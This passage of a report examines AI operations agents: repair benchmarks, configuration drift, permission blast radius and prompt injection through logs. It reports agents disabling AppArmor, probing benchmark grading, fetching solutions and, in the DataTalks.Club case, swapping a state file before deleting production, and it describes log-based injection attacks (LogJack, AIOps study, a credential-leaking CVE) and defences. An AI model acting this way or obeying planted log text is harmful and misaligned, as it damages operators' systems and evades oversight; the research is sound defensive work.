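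The researchers also tested every method on the same single schedule of faults for each application. When they ran ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on two other schedules for one application, it scored 7.3 and 17.0, compared with 20.1 on the original. Its intervention risk ranged from 14% to 59%. They didn't report harm to users for these runs, so it's unclear whether RAG's 150.5% figure would hold on another schedule.

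Runbook's 179 changes followed a fixed table: roll back when errors or slow responses set off an alert, add replicas when a service is unavailable, and restart in most other cases. Only four of those changes reached a fault that was later repaired. If Runbook's 111.0% reflects real harm, the cause was frequent, poorly chosen changes, which don't require a language model.

SRE-Marathon therefore gives good evidence that these agents repaired very little under heavy load, but it doesn't show whether they left users better or worse off. SREGym doesn't show this either, because it reports whether agents succeeded and how long they took, not how much harm their failed attempts did.

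### Results with newer models

Tian and colleagues chose Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna partly because the models are cheap, with a budget of under $8 per run. The researchers acknowledge that neither is the most capable model available. Cost is a reasonable concern because operations teams handle many alerts, but a company that trusts an agent with production might well pay for a better model.

Evidence on how much a stronger model would help comes mostly from tests of diagnosis. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, published results for ITBench-AA, a version of ITBench. Agents have to name the component responsible for a fault, so restarting everything scores nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 47%, while the much smaller open model Gemma 4 31B scored 37%. Opus cost $5.38 per task and Gemma 14 cents, according to a post on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing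 AI models. Longer investigations didn't reliably improve scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns on average and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 and scored about 46%.

Those models are now several generations old, and results on SREGym have improved greatly since the spring. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* (2026) that Cognition's operations agent, Devin Oncall, succeeded at both diagnosis and repair in 100% of its test runs. The best agent in May managed 60.7%. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the company's chart is labelled "SREGym-Lite" and the test may have covered fewer than the 90 original problems. Still, given the perfect score, the weaknesses Clark and colleagues found in the spring may not persist in the newest agents.

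Rachleff and colleagues describe similar weaknesses in earlier agents. They write that until the past year, agents were too eager to declare that they had found the answer, explored too narrowly, and attempted large code changes when a rollback or more replicas would have been enough. They also report that Devin handled half of all incidents from start to finish at one customer, the investment platform AngelList. That share is impressive for live systems but well below the benchmark result. Some of the other incidents may have needed a decision or access that the company reserves for people.

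The monitoring company Datadog also used SREGym to test Scout 1.0, a model it trained to investigate production problems. *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Datadog found Scout competitive with leading models on the benchmark at no more than half the cost. On Datadog's own test incidents, a cheaper setting of Scout matched Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol for between a third and an eighth of the cost. Datadog uses Scout to gather evidence and identify likely causes before an engineer starts work, so a mistake in that role wastes the engineer's time but doesn't restart a live service.

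No comparable SRE-Marathon results seem to exist yet for the strongest models of late 2026. A perfect score on single faults doesn't show how an agent would handle six at once, two minutes at a time. Stronger models might recognise the right remedy sooner, which would have helped Claude Code with the bad image tag. But they would still have to wait for a rollback to finish, and if they made more changes in the same hour, they would have more chances to disrupt a working service.

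## How do agents cause configuration drift, and why is it hard to see?

SREGym and SRE-Marathon stop checking the system soon after a repair. In a real company, the setting the agent changed stays on the system, and a deployment or restart may undo the change days later.

### Three values for one setting

One setting can have several values at once. For example, the connection limit on the shop's stock database has a declared value in the repository, a saved value that the database loads when it starts, and a running value that it currently enforces, which is part of the live state. A deployment replaces both the saved and running values with the declared value. A restart replaces only the running value, using the saved value.

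Suppose all three are 300 and the shop needs 400. A change that reaches only some of the three places creates a mismatch.

| Mismatch | Declared | Saved | Running | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live change that nobody declared | 300 | 400 | 400 | The next deployment brings back 300 |
| Declared change that nobody applied | 400 | 300 | 300 | The fault continues until a deployment succeeds |
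| Running value that nobody saved | 300 | 300 | 400 | The next restart brings back 300 |

The second row is easy to overlook when an agent repairs faults through pull requests. A colleague merges the agent's change and the agent reports the fault as fixed, but the deployment has failed or somebody has paused it.

Drift at time t can be written as a set:

D(t) = { k : d(k, t) ≠ r(k, t) }

Here k is a setting, d is its declared value and r is its running value. The connection limit belongs to D in all three rows. The formula doesn't include the saved value, which can hide a problem. If an agent changes only the running value to 400 and somebody then writes 400 in the repository without deploying it, D is empty, but a restart still brings back 300.

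The formula also doesn't distinguish accidental differences from intentional ones. An autoscaler's replica count often differs from the number in the file, but the team wants it to, so it isn't really drift. No tool can determine from the two values alone whether a difference is intentional.

### The connection limit over four days

The storefront's ten replicas and checkout's four hold 280 of the database's 300 connections. Early on Tuesday, a new stock report starts and tries to open 40 more. The database refuses 20 of them, which triggers an alert. At 02:00, the agent raises the connection limit to 400 on the live system, and the alert clears.

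Reconcilers differ in whether they undo direct changes. Argo CD, a widely used reconciler for Kubernetes, undoes changes made directly to the cluster only if the team turns on an option called self-heal.

With self-heal on, the reconciler restores 300 within a few minutes. The database starts refusing connections again, the alert returns, and the agent raises the limit again. If each round takes five minutes and the report finishes at 02:35, the agent makes seven changes, the last at 02:30. By morning the declared and running values are both 300, so a drift check finds nothing. The agent's log shows seven successful repairs, and the same thing will happen the next night. An agent that noticed the pattern could stop it by switching off self-heal, but that would leave the other settings unprotected too.

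With self-heal off, the limit stays at 400 and the report runs without trouble on Wednesday and Thursday. On Thursday afternoon, a developer merges a change to a logging option in the same file. The deployment applies the whole file, including the old limit of 300, and the errors return early on Friday. The on-call engineer sees that Thursday's deployment was the last change and rolls it back. The rollback doesn't help because the previous version of the file also sets the limit to 300.

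The delay can make the fault worse. If the team has meanwhile raised the storefront to 14 replicas, the two services alone need 360 connections. Thursday's deployment then takes connections from customers rather than from a night-time report.

The repository doesn't explain why the connection limit was 400. The reason is in the agent's session log, if anybody kept it. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026) argue in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* that agent failures often show up as missing records rather than error messages, and that the service can look healthy in the meantime. They propose a design and report no experiments, but the connection limit fits their description.

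The agent could have avoided both outcomes by changing the file. Argo CD checks the repository every three minutes by default, so the reconciler would have picked up the change soon after somebody merged it. But the person who has to approve the merge is probably asleep at two in the morning.

### Autoscalers and other agents

An autoscaler can also undo an agent's change. In an example from a Packt book, someone manually scales a service from two replicas to ten, although the autoscaler's maximum is five. Kubernetes creates the eight new replicas, but about half a minute later only five replicas remain. An agent that counted the replicas right after its command would have found ten and reported success.

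The conflict can also start with the file. CNCFStack's *Add recommendation for Deployment when HPA is enabled* explains that if the file still contains a replica count, Kubernetes returns to that count every time somebody applies a change to the deployment. Suppose the autoscaler has raised checkout from four replicas to nine for the evening. An agent applies the file to correct a memory limit, which is harmless in itself, but Kubernetes also cuts checkout back to four replicas at the busiest hour.

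Two agents with different goals can keep undoing each other's work. Suppose a cost-saving agent lowers the checkout service's memory limit at night, when the service needs little. The next evening, checkout runs out of memory and crashes, so the operations agent raises the limit. Every edit restarts the service. Each agent's log contains only sensible decisions, so an engineer has to read both to see the cycle. SREGym and SRE-Marathon test one method at a time, so they can't show how often this would happen.

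Agents can also overwrite each other by accident. If two agents read the same configuration and each writes back a complete copy with its own edit, the second write erases the first agent's edit. Kubernetes can refuse a write based on an outdated copy, but only if the caller specifies which version it read.

### What agents leave behind after a repair

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' repairs last and whether agents clean up after themselves. Its 12 tasks include restoring power to a physical server and setting up a storage cluster. Each of 18 combinations of coding agent and model had three attempts per task on a freshly built system. The agents had administrator rights and usually 30 minutes. Software then checked the system against conditions that the agents hadn't seen.

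The average scores ranged from 45.5% to 89.2%. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly.

| Type of check | Question | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Does the service work now? | 1,276 of 1,395 (91.5%) |
| Durability | Does the repair survive a restart or a fresh application of the configuration? | 131 of 162 (80.9%) |
| Cleanup | Are leftovers and outdated settings gone? | 189 of 486 (38.9%) |

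The rows cover different mixes of tasks, so they don't follow the same repairs from one stage to the next.

The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, each attempted 54 times. In one, the settings of Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on large computers, had drifted from their intended values. This task had eight cleanup checks per attempt, and agents passed 188 of 432 (44%). The other task had one cleanup check per attempt, and agents passed one of 54. The combined figure therefore mostly reflects the Slurm task.

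The second task recreates a real incident at a university computing centre that uses Pelican, software for sharing scientific data between institutions. Somebody had rebuilt a server, and its new key didn't match the one in a central registry, so clients couldn't fetch data. Some agents stopped when a status display read "approved", although the registry still held the old key. Others corrected the key but cut off another server. One attempt, with Grok 4.5, closed the incident completely. Other strong attempts passed 14 of 15 checks, failing only because they didn't remove a marker showing that the incident was still open.

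Nearly all the agents missed this step, even though they differed widely on other tasks, so the instructions may have been unclear. A leftover marker is also closer to an unfinished administrative step than to drift. The Slurm result is more relevant because some of its checks tested for scheduler limits that were still wrong after the repair.

Agents also missed settings that ordinary health checks don't show. In one task, a Ceph storage cluster was slow to restore its copies of data, partly because of a limit in its configuration database. Agents repaired the visible fault but left the limit in place. Of the 18 combinations, 15 made this kind of mistake at least once, though the share of attempts with the mistake could be much lower.

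An agent can change a system just by inspecting it. In a database recovery task, the missing data was in a log of recent changes. Opening the database before copying the log could trigger a routine cleanup that discarded the data. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once.

#### Security protection off on seven machines

While setting up a Ceph cluster, agents in two combinations switched off AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits what each program may do, on all seven machines. Its rules for a single program were blocking the installation, and other agents dealt with the problem more narrowly. Storage works just as well without AppArmor, so testing the storage won't reveal that the protection is gone.

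Gao and colleagues found these cases by having a language model review the agents' commands for dangerous actions. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, or 0.16%. Of these, 22 tried to inspect the benchmark's grading, three destroyed files and two switched off AppArmor. One combination fetched the published solution twice, and the researchers left the affected scores unchanged.

Most commands only read something, and a single command can remove protection from seven machines, so the low percentage doesn't measure risk. The review was also incomplete. Logs existed for 515 of the 648 scheduled attempts, and for two of the Gemini models they covered only four of 72. The researchers recorded the flags but kept no complete record of what the model had reviewed and cleared, so a combination without flags isn't necessarily safe.

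### DataTalks.Club and the wrong state file

Claude Code erased the course website of DataTalks.Club, a community that teaches data engineering. Its owner, Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata. The live system and its declared configuration seem to have matched at the start, but there was a mismatch in the record that linked them.

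Grigorev managed the site with Terraform, a program that creates cloud resources from files that declare them. Terraform keeps a *state file*, which lists the real resources it manages and links each one to its declaration. Without this file, Terraform treats every declared resource as missing.

1. On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code on a new laptop to add a second website to the same Terraform project. The agent had advised keeping the two apart, but sharing saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The state file was still on the old computer.
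2. Terraform therefore planned to create everything again. In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls a plan for about a hundred resources instead of five or six. The agent was running without permission checks and had already begun to create them when Grigorev stopped it.
3. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates and leave production alone. Meanwhile he copied an archive with the old state file to the new laptop and told the agent about it.
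4. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent then suggested deleting everything in the state file with a single Terraform command, as a simpler way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev agreed. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the production system.

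The first state file left out existing resources, so Terraform built duplicates of them. The second listed far more than the duplicates, including the originals, so Terraform deleted the originals. Terraform worked as designed both times. Comparing declared and live values would not have warned anybody, because the settings themselves were right.

The automatic backups disappeared with the database. Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to the bill, and got an answer in roughly 40 minutes. AWS still had a backup that customers couldn't see. Restoring that backup to the account took 24 hours, and Grigorev then used it to rebuild the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

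Grigorev takes the blame and told Rootly that Claude had only run a command he had approved. He did approve it, but the agent itself had swapped the state file, so it had information that Grigorev lacked when he agreed. Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for confirmation, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, which skips that pause. He has since moved the state file to shared storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop.

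### How teams detect drift

The basic method is to compare each declared value with the live one. Kubernetes has a command for this, and its *Horizontal Manual Scaling for a Deployment* recommends running the command before applying an edited file. In the four-day example, it would have shown the developer on Thursday that the deployment was about to lower the connection limit. Argo CD marks an application as "out of sync" when the cluster differs from the repository. Terraform compares its declared files and its state file with what the cloud reports.

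#### Resources that nobody declared

These comparisons start from a list of known resources. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a cloud has no single place where Terraform can look up everything that exists. Terraform has to query each resource separately, and it queries only those in its state file.

Suppose an agent creates a temporary server to investigate a fault, opens a port to connect to it, and leaves both in place. If the agent opened the port by changing a firewall that Terraform manages, Terraform can find the open port. If it created a new firewall for the server, Terraform finds neither the firewall nor the server. In the notation above, they have no declared value, so Terraform has nothing to compare them with.

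Some commercial tools search the whole cloud account for such resources. They have to keep sending requests for every region and resource type, which costs money, can exceed the provider's limits and delays detection. An audit log is a better starting point, because cloud providers can record every change, however it was made. But the log doesn't show whether anyone wants to keep a change, and it doesn't cover changes inside a machine, such as switching off AppArmor.

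#### Too many differences

A detector can also find so many differences that people stop reading them. Argo CD's *Diffing Customization* lists several reasons why an application can be out of sync immediately after a successful update. For example, another program in the cluster may change the configuration as it arrives, or a template may generate a new random value each time it runs.

Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, tested a tool that sorts differences by severity. The test used 62 changes to a purpose-built AWS system, of which 34 were ordinary autoscaling and only eight affected security. Showing only the two highest severity levels left 17 alerts, including seven of the eight security changes. The paper gives this as 94%, but seven out of eight is 87.5%. Bhagvanthakur chose the mix of changes, so the share of autoscaling doesn't show how much noise a real company has.

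The scans often failed. At first, Terraform could check only 20% of the test projects, mostly because files with input values were missing. After a fix, it could check 85%. A team that sees no alert from one of the projects Terraform still couldn't check might assume that the project has not drifted.

#### Agents as detectors

An agent that looks for drift can mistake a broken tool for a broken system. Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) address this in *RIVA* by requiring two different checks of the same property before the agent may reach a conclusion. When they made some monitoring tools return empty results, their system solved 50.0% of tasks, compared with 27.3% for a simpler agent.

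With working tools, however, the system solved only 43.8%. Broken tools shouldn't help, so chance or a different mix of tasks probably explains part of these figures. The tasks also involved general fault diagnosis rather than drift detection. Checking twice is still sensible, but this experiment provides little evidence of how well agents detect drift.

### Writing live changes back into the files

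Once a team has found a difference, it can restore the declared value or update the file. Updating the file by hand is slow, and Yang and colleagues built an agent, NSync, to do it. NSync reads the cloud's audit log, discards read-only requests, and works out the net effect of the rest, so it ignores a server that somebody created and then deleted. It edits the Terraform files to match, checks which differences remain, and reviews its own edits. It can't test an edit by applying it, because that would change the live system.

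The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each. They compared it with a general agent that had a shell and file-editing tools. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

| | General agent | NSync |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 49% | 80% |
| Correct at least once in three attempts | 71% | 97% |
| Average tokens used per attempt | 690,000 | 470,000 |

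The 97% figure depends on the researchers knowing the right answer for every case, which let them tell which of three attempts was correct. A company doesn't have those answers, so its results would be closer to the single-attempt figure, with one update in five wrong.

The general agent often failed because of how Terraform reports differences. Terraform treats the declared files as correct and proposes changing the live system to match them. In some runs, the agent therefore concluded that it should remove the drift by applying the old configuration, which would have undone the change it was supposed to record. NSync has a tool that presents the same differences as updates the files still need. On one project, removing this tool lowered NSync's success over three attempts from 98% to 60%.

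NSync's designers assume that every live change should be kept, and they leave separating good changes from bad ones to later work. This is risky when an agent made the change. In the earlier example, an agent ran checkout under an account with permission to change anything in the cluster. A tool like NSync for Kubernetes would write that account into the repository. This would remove the drift, but no later deployment would remove the excessive permission.

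A model can choose the right change and still edit the file incorrectly. Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, gave models 83 simple changes to make in Kubernetes files, five times each. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote its edits as patches, a strict program rejected over 97% of them, mostly because the line numbers were wrong. A more tolerant program accepted 96%, but 14% of all the patches changed the wrong thing without any error message. When the program also ignored spacing, this rose to 20%. Such errors can happen when two services in one file have identical lines for processor time and the patch changes the wrong one.

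After a deployment, a misplaced edit like this is in both the repository and the cluster. The two match, so D is empty, even though one service still has the old value and another has a value that nobody chose.

Rewriting the whole file worked in 97.6% of runs with the same model, but six of the 83 changes succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Davineni's solution lets the model name only the resource, the setting and the new value, and ordinary software makes the edit. This succeeded in all 415 runs, as expected, since every method received the correct change in advance. About 80 of the 83 changes were in a single file, so the error rates might be quite different elsewhere, but the principle of leaving the edit to ordinary software doesn't depend on them.

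### Do people cause less drift?

Human operators caused drift long before agents did. Bhagvanthakur cites a 2024 report by Firefly, a company that sells drift tools, in which two thirds of organisations had measurable drift every week. In interviews at a large cloud provider, Yang and colleagues learned that engineers bypass the declared files when they need a fast fix during an incident, want to try several values before choosing one, or need extra logging to look for a fault. The engineers don't always update the files afterwards.

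The objection is right that agents didn't introduce a new mechanism. A person who raised the connection limit at 02:00 would have caused the same problem for Thursday's deployment. No study seems to have compared how often people and agents cause configuration drift, so we can't say that agents are worse.

Agents may still cause more drift in total than engineers if companies let them make more changes. An engineer might remember an earlier repair when the same error returns, or mention it to a colleague. An agent that starts each incident afresh will know about its earlier change only if it saved a note and reads it.

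On the other hand, people skip the file mainly because updating it is tedious, which shouldn't deter an agent. It could raise the limit at 02:00 and, a minute later, open a pull request with the new value and the reason. Agents may not do this unless somebody asks. Stratus mostly patched the live system on SREGym, but that benchmark gives credit for a working application and none for an updated repository.

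## How can control of one agent spread to other systems?

When an agent ran checkout under the deployment software's account, anyone who later broke into checkout could use that account's permissions. An attacker can also take control of the agent itself and use all its permissions, which often give access to systems that aren't named in any of its tools.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, on a system shared by many customers. Customers could choose the file where the compiler wrote debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so its operators allowed it to write files in its own directory, which also contained the billing records. One customer chose the billing file for the debugging output. The customer had no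 permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who doesn't have it. Nobody broke into the compiler, and Hardy writes that its code was correct until the operators gave it the extra permission. It then had authority from both the customer and the operators, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Hardy's solution is a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it, so a customer without a capability for the billing file couldn't have passed one to the compiler.

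An operations agent is in a similar position. It works for the engineers who deployed it, but it reads text from many other people, including customers whose input ends up in error messages and colleagues who edit the wiki. It issues every command with the same credential, even when it is following an instruction that a customer hid in a log.

The compiler's problem was fixable because separate parts of its code wrote the two files, so engineers could give each part the right authority. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies. A programmer can mark a value as data so that a database never executes it. A language model lacks this separation because it processes both instructions and data as text to continue. David C therefore thinks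 developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and should limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds.

The post includes a rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule is hard to apply to an operations agent. After reading a log that contains an anonymous customer's input, the agent would have only an anonymous customer's privileges and couldn't restart checkout.

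### Counting what an agent can reach

Engineers can draw permissions as a graph, with a point for each identity and system. An arrow from u to v means that whoever controls u can also control or use v. If E is the set of arrows and a is the agent's account, the set of things an attacker can reach grows step by step:

R₀ = {a}

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ { v : (u, v) ∈ E for some u in Rₙ }

The calculation ends when a step adds nothing new. The final set is the agent's real blast radius, which can be much larger than the list of systems named in its tools.

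*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, draws a similar graph and labels each arrow with the attacker's technique and the conditions it needs. It links overly broad cloud tokens to lateral movement. Such a graph can be dangerously incomplete if people don't know everything a token allows. At PocketOS, for example, nobody knew that the token for managing domains could also delete storage volumes.

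#### From two services to nine targets

Suppose the shop's agent has tools for two services, the storefront and checkout. Both run in one *namespace*, a named section of the cluster. So that the agent can repair them, its account has permission to create and change *workloads*, the programs that Kubernetes runs, anywhere in that namespace. The stock database is in another namespace, but its password is stored in the same namespace as checkout, which needs it.

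The namespace also contains a small program that updates the shop's DNS records. It runs under its own service account, which can edit every record of shop.example. The agent's account has no DNS permissions.

An attacker who controls the agent can still change the DNS records, because whoever creates a workload also chooses the service account it runs under. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, permission to create workloads in a namespace implicitly grants the access of every service account there, as well as access to the namespace's stored passwords. The attacker could therefore have the agent create a workload that runs under the DNS updater's account.

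An attacker who controls the DNS records can also obtain certificates by adding the record that a certificate authority looks for. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, describes this check in *Challenge Types*. The digital rights group EFF explains that someone who controls the DNS records and has a valid certificate can intercept connections, read them and pass them on to the real server, and that most people would find this very hard to detect.

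| What the attacker reaches | Steps from the agent's account | How | Does a tool name it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storefront | 1 | Change the workload | Yes |
| Checkout | 1 | Change the workload | Yes |
| Database password | 1 | Create a workload that can read it | No |
| DNS updater's account | 1 | Create a workload that runs under it | No |
| Stock database | 2 | Log in with the password | No |
| DNS records of shop.example | 2 | Use the updater's permissions | No |
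| Certificates for shop.example | 3 | Prove control of the name through DNS | No |
| Staff email | 3 | Redirect the domain's mail | No |
| Customers' connections to the shop | 4 | Redirect them and present a valid certificate | No |

Two of these nine targets appear by name in the agent's tools. With the agent's account, an attacker can reach four of the targets in one step and all nine in four steps. Reaching the target in the last row requires both the DNS records and a certificate. A simple arrow can't show that both are required, but here the attacker already has them.

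Now suppose the team installed the DNS updater six months after it set up the agent. Before that, an attacker could reach only the storefront, checkout, the password and the database. Installing the updater raised the number of things an attacker could reach from four to nine, although nobody changed the agent's permissions. As with Hardy's compiler, a safe arrangement became unsafe when somebody added a permission elsewhere. Someone who reviewed only the agent's account would miss the problem.

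The updater may also have more authority than it needs. According to EFF, a program that renews certificates only has to edit one kind of record under one special name, but most DNS providers didn't offer such narrow permissions when EFF wrote about this several years ago.

#### What the graph leaves out

The graph shows what an attacker could do, but not how likely it is. The cluster may have a rule that rejects workloads under the updater's account, or an engineer may notice the new program before it does any harm. The harm also varies across the nine targets. Reading customers' payment details is much worse than restarting the storefront.

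On the other hand, teams can easily overlook arrows because permission names are misleading. Kubernetes warns that permission to list stored secrets also reveals their contents. Another permission that looks read-only lets its holder run commands in every program on a machine through that machine's management interface. These commands bypass the control plane's audit log and its rules for incoming changes. A "read-only" agent with this permission could reach far more than the shop's agent could.

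### A first hold through the logs

An outsider with no account on the shop's systems can begin by submitting text that the agent will read. Suppose a customer enters something that checkout can't process. Checkout records an error message, which often includes what the customer typed. When the agent later investigates the error, it reads the customer's text among genuine diagnostic messages.

Two studies have measured how often agents act on such text. Both used test systems, so their results are demonstrations of what is possible.

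#### LogJack

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) is a benchmark of 42 records in five categories, including application logs, error reports and output from software builds. Thirty-two contain planted instructions and ten are harmless. The planted commands would, for example, widen an identity's permissions, copy data out of the company or run the attacker's own code. Shah stored the records in real AWS resources, but the test software intercepted every command the agents issued, so none of them ran.

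In April 2026, Shah tested eight models with three versions of the instructions. In the "active" version, the agent could investigate and fix problems. In the "passive" version, it was told to report its findings without running any fixes. For each version, each model faced each of the 32 attacks five times, for a total of 160 trials per model.

| Model | Issued the planted command word for word, active | Issued any dangerous command, active | Flagged the attack, active | Issued the planted command, passive |
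|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% |

Six of the eight models issued commands that would have let an outsider run code on the company's machines. The other two, both Claude models, never did. Telling the agent to change nothing stopped nearly all the attacks, except on Llama, but a company that bought an agent to repair its systems can't use that instruction all the time.

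A model can recognise an attack and still be affected by it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged most of the attacks and never copied a planted command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 31 of 160 trials. It issued none in 50 trials with harmless records, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 18% of trials with harmless records, slightly more often than in the attacks, so only the 8.8% of trials in which it copied the planted command are clear evidence that the planted text influenced it.

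Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless records. Some of those records were reports of resolved incidents that listed the steps engineers had already taken. Shah points out that an agent that repeats such steps can cause an outage without any attacker.

In one case, Gemini identified a planted command as suspicious and removed an address it would have sent data to. Gemini then issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting if the test software hadn't intercepted it. An attacker could exploit this by including one obvious threat for the model to remove.

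The percentages depend on Shah's methods. Shah wrote all the attacks by hand and used unvalidated text patterns to identify dangerous commands. The agents could also run any command, whereas a production agent may have narrower tools.

#### AI Oops

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, the attacker also controls when the agent starts work. The researchers' software explores an application's public pages and sends malformed requests, many of which leave the attacker's text in logs or other monitoring data. More than 100 errors in a minute trigger an alert that starts the agent. The agent then investigates the errors the attacker caused, using data that contains the attacker's text.

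The planted text offers a plausible but false explanation of the errors and a remedy that would weaken the system, without telling the agent to abandon its task. The researchers used three such remedies: adding an untrusted source of software, going back to a version with known security holes, and weakening a security setting.

The researchers tested three planted remedies on three applications, two types of agent and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. A trial counted as a success for the attacker if the agent's proposed repair matched the planted remedy. Another language model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 cases they checked by hand.

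The attacks succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials. They succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 (84%) than against the older GPT-4o (96%). The application mattered about as much. On the social network, error logs contained the attacker's text almost unchanged, and 97% of attacks succeeded. On the hotel site, the text survived only inside recorded web addresses, which garbled it, and 82% succeeded. When the agent worked on a schedule rather than in response to an alert, 11 of 15 attacks succeeded.

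Ordinary prompt injections all failed, even in the easiest set-up for an attacker. The researchers tried ten common phrasings, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. In just over half of the runs, the agent recognised an attack and suggested countermeasures. Most other runs ended with an unrelated repair. The agents were fooled instead by text that looked like help with their task.

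Differences in method can explain why GPT-4o's rate is 96% here and 52.5% on LogJack. LogJack requires the agent's first dangerous command to match the planted one exactly, while Pasquini and colleagues accept a proposal with the same meaning. Their attacker also creates the fault that the false explanation seems to solve. Neither study attacked the weakened system afterward, so both measure how often an attacker gains a foothold, not how far the attacker then spreads.

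Pasquini and colleagues first posted their paper in August 2025, so the models they tested are now old. LogJack covers newer models, but it also predates the leading models of late 2026. The gap between Llama and the Claude models suggests that training can help a lot. But an attacker can try many times, so a low success rate per attempt may still be enough.

#### Why filters miss these attacks

Both studies tested commercial prompt-injection filters. On LogJack's 32 attacks, Microsoft's filter caught one and Google's caught none. An open-source filter from ProtectAI caught one and also flagged a harmless record. Amazon's filter doesn't check what tools return, so it couldn't have caught any.

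The same filters recognised all the planted instructions when Shah removed the log formatting around them. Timestamps, service names and error codes apparently make an instruction look like routine operational text. Many genuine logs and manuals contain instructions for fixing faults, so a stricter filter might also block useful advice. Shah reported the results to Google, which replied that bypasses of its safety filters were outside its reward programme.

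Pasquini and colleagues got similar results with tailored attacks. Microsoft's filter and one from Meta detected none of them, and a research filter called DataSentinel detected 15%. None of the three flagged clean data, so a company that tested them only for false alarms would have found no problem.

#### Removing the outsider's words

Pasquini and colleagues propose AIOpsShield, a defence that doesn't try to recognise attacks. Before the agent goes into service, the software sends a harmless marker through every public input it can find and records where the marker appears in the monitoring data, which identifies the places that outsiders can fill. A language model then writes a template for each kind of record, and the researchers advise engineers to check these. The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

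While the agent works, the software replaces the text in those places with neutral labels, such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 50 errors. Engineers can read the original logs.

When the researchers repeated their attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded. To test whether the defence impaired normal work, they gave an agent 12 diagnosis and repair tasks, three times each, with no attack under way. It completed 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

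The agent's usefulness may drop more in practice, because all 12 tasks involved either a wrong network port or a missing database user, and an agent can diagnose both without knowing what a customer typed. If checkout crashed whenever a customer's name contained an apostrophe, the agent would see crashes for User#12 and User#31 but could not notice the apostrophe. A person with the original logs could find it quickly.

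The researchers acknowledge that the defence also has gaps. It can miss an input that nobody tested or a record with no regular structure. It protects only monitoring data, so an attacker who can edit a manual or supply a malicious tool can still influence the agent. The perfect result is probably optimistic because the researchers repeated their original attacks rather than designing new ones against the defence.

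### When the credential leaves the company

So far, the attacker has needed the agent for every step. If the attacker obtains the agent's credential, the agent is no longer necessary.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-47250* (2026) describes a flaw in mcp-server-kubernetes, an open-source tool server that lets agents manage a cluster. One of its tools passed the caller's options to Kubernetes' command-line program without restricting them. Text in a log could therefore lead an agent to make a request that sent the operator's credential to an attacker's machine. The attacker could then use the credential on the cluster with all the operator's permissions.

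In GitLab's example, the attacker is a developer who is allowed to deploy programs but isn't an administrator. The developer's program writes a line to its own log, and an operator with broad permissions later asks an agent to read that log. The agent becomes the confused deputy between two people in the same company. This adds an arrow to the graph from "can write to a log" to "can do whatever the operator can do".

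The discoverers first showed, without using a cluster, that the tool could leak a credential. They then demonstrated the whole attack on a live local test cluster, with Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku as the agent. GitLab doesn't report how often the model followed the instruction, and it reports no use of the flaw by real attackers. It rates the severity as medium, 6.1 out of 10, and says version 3.7.0 fixes the flaw.

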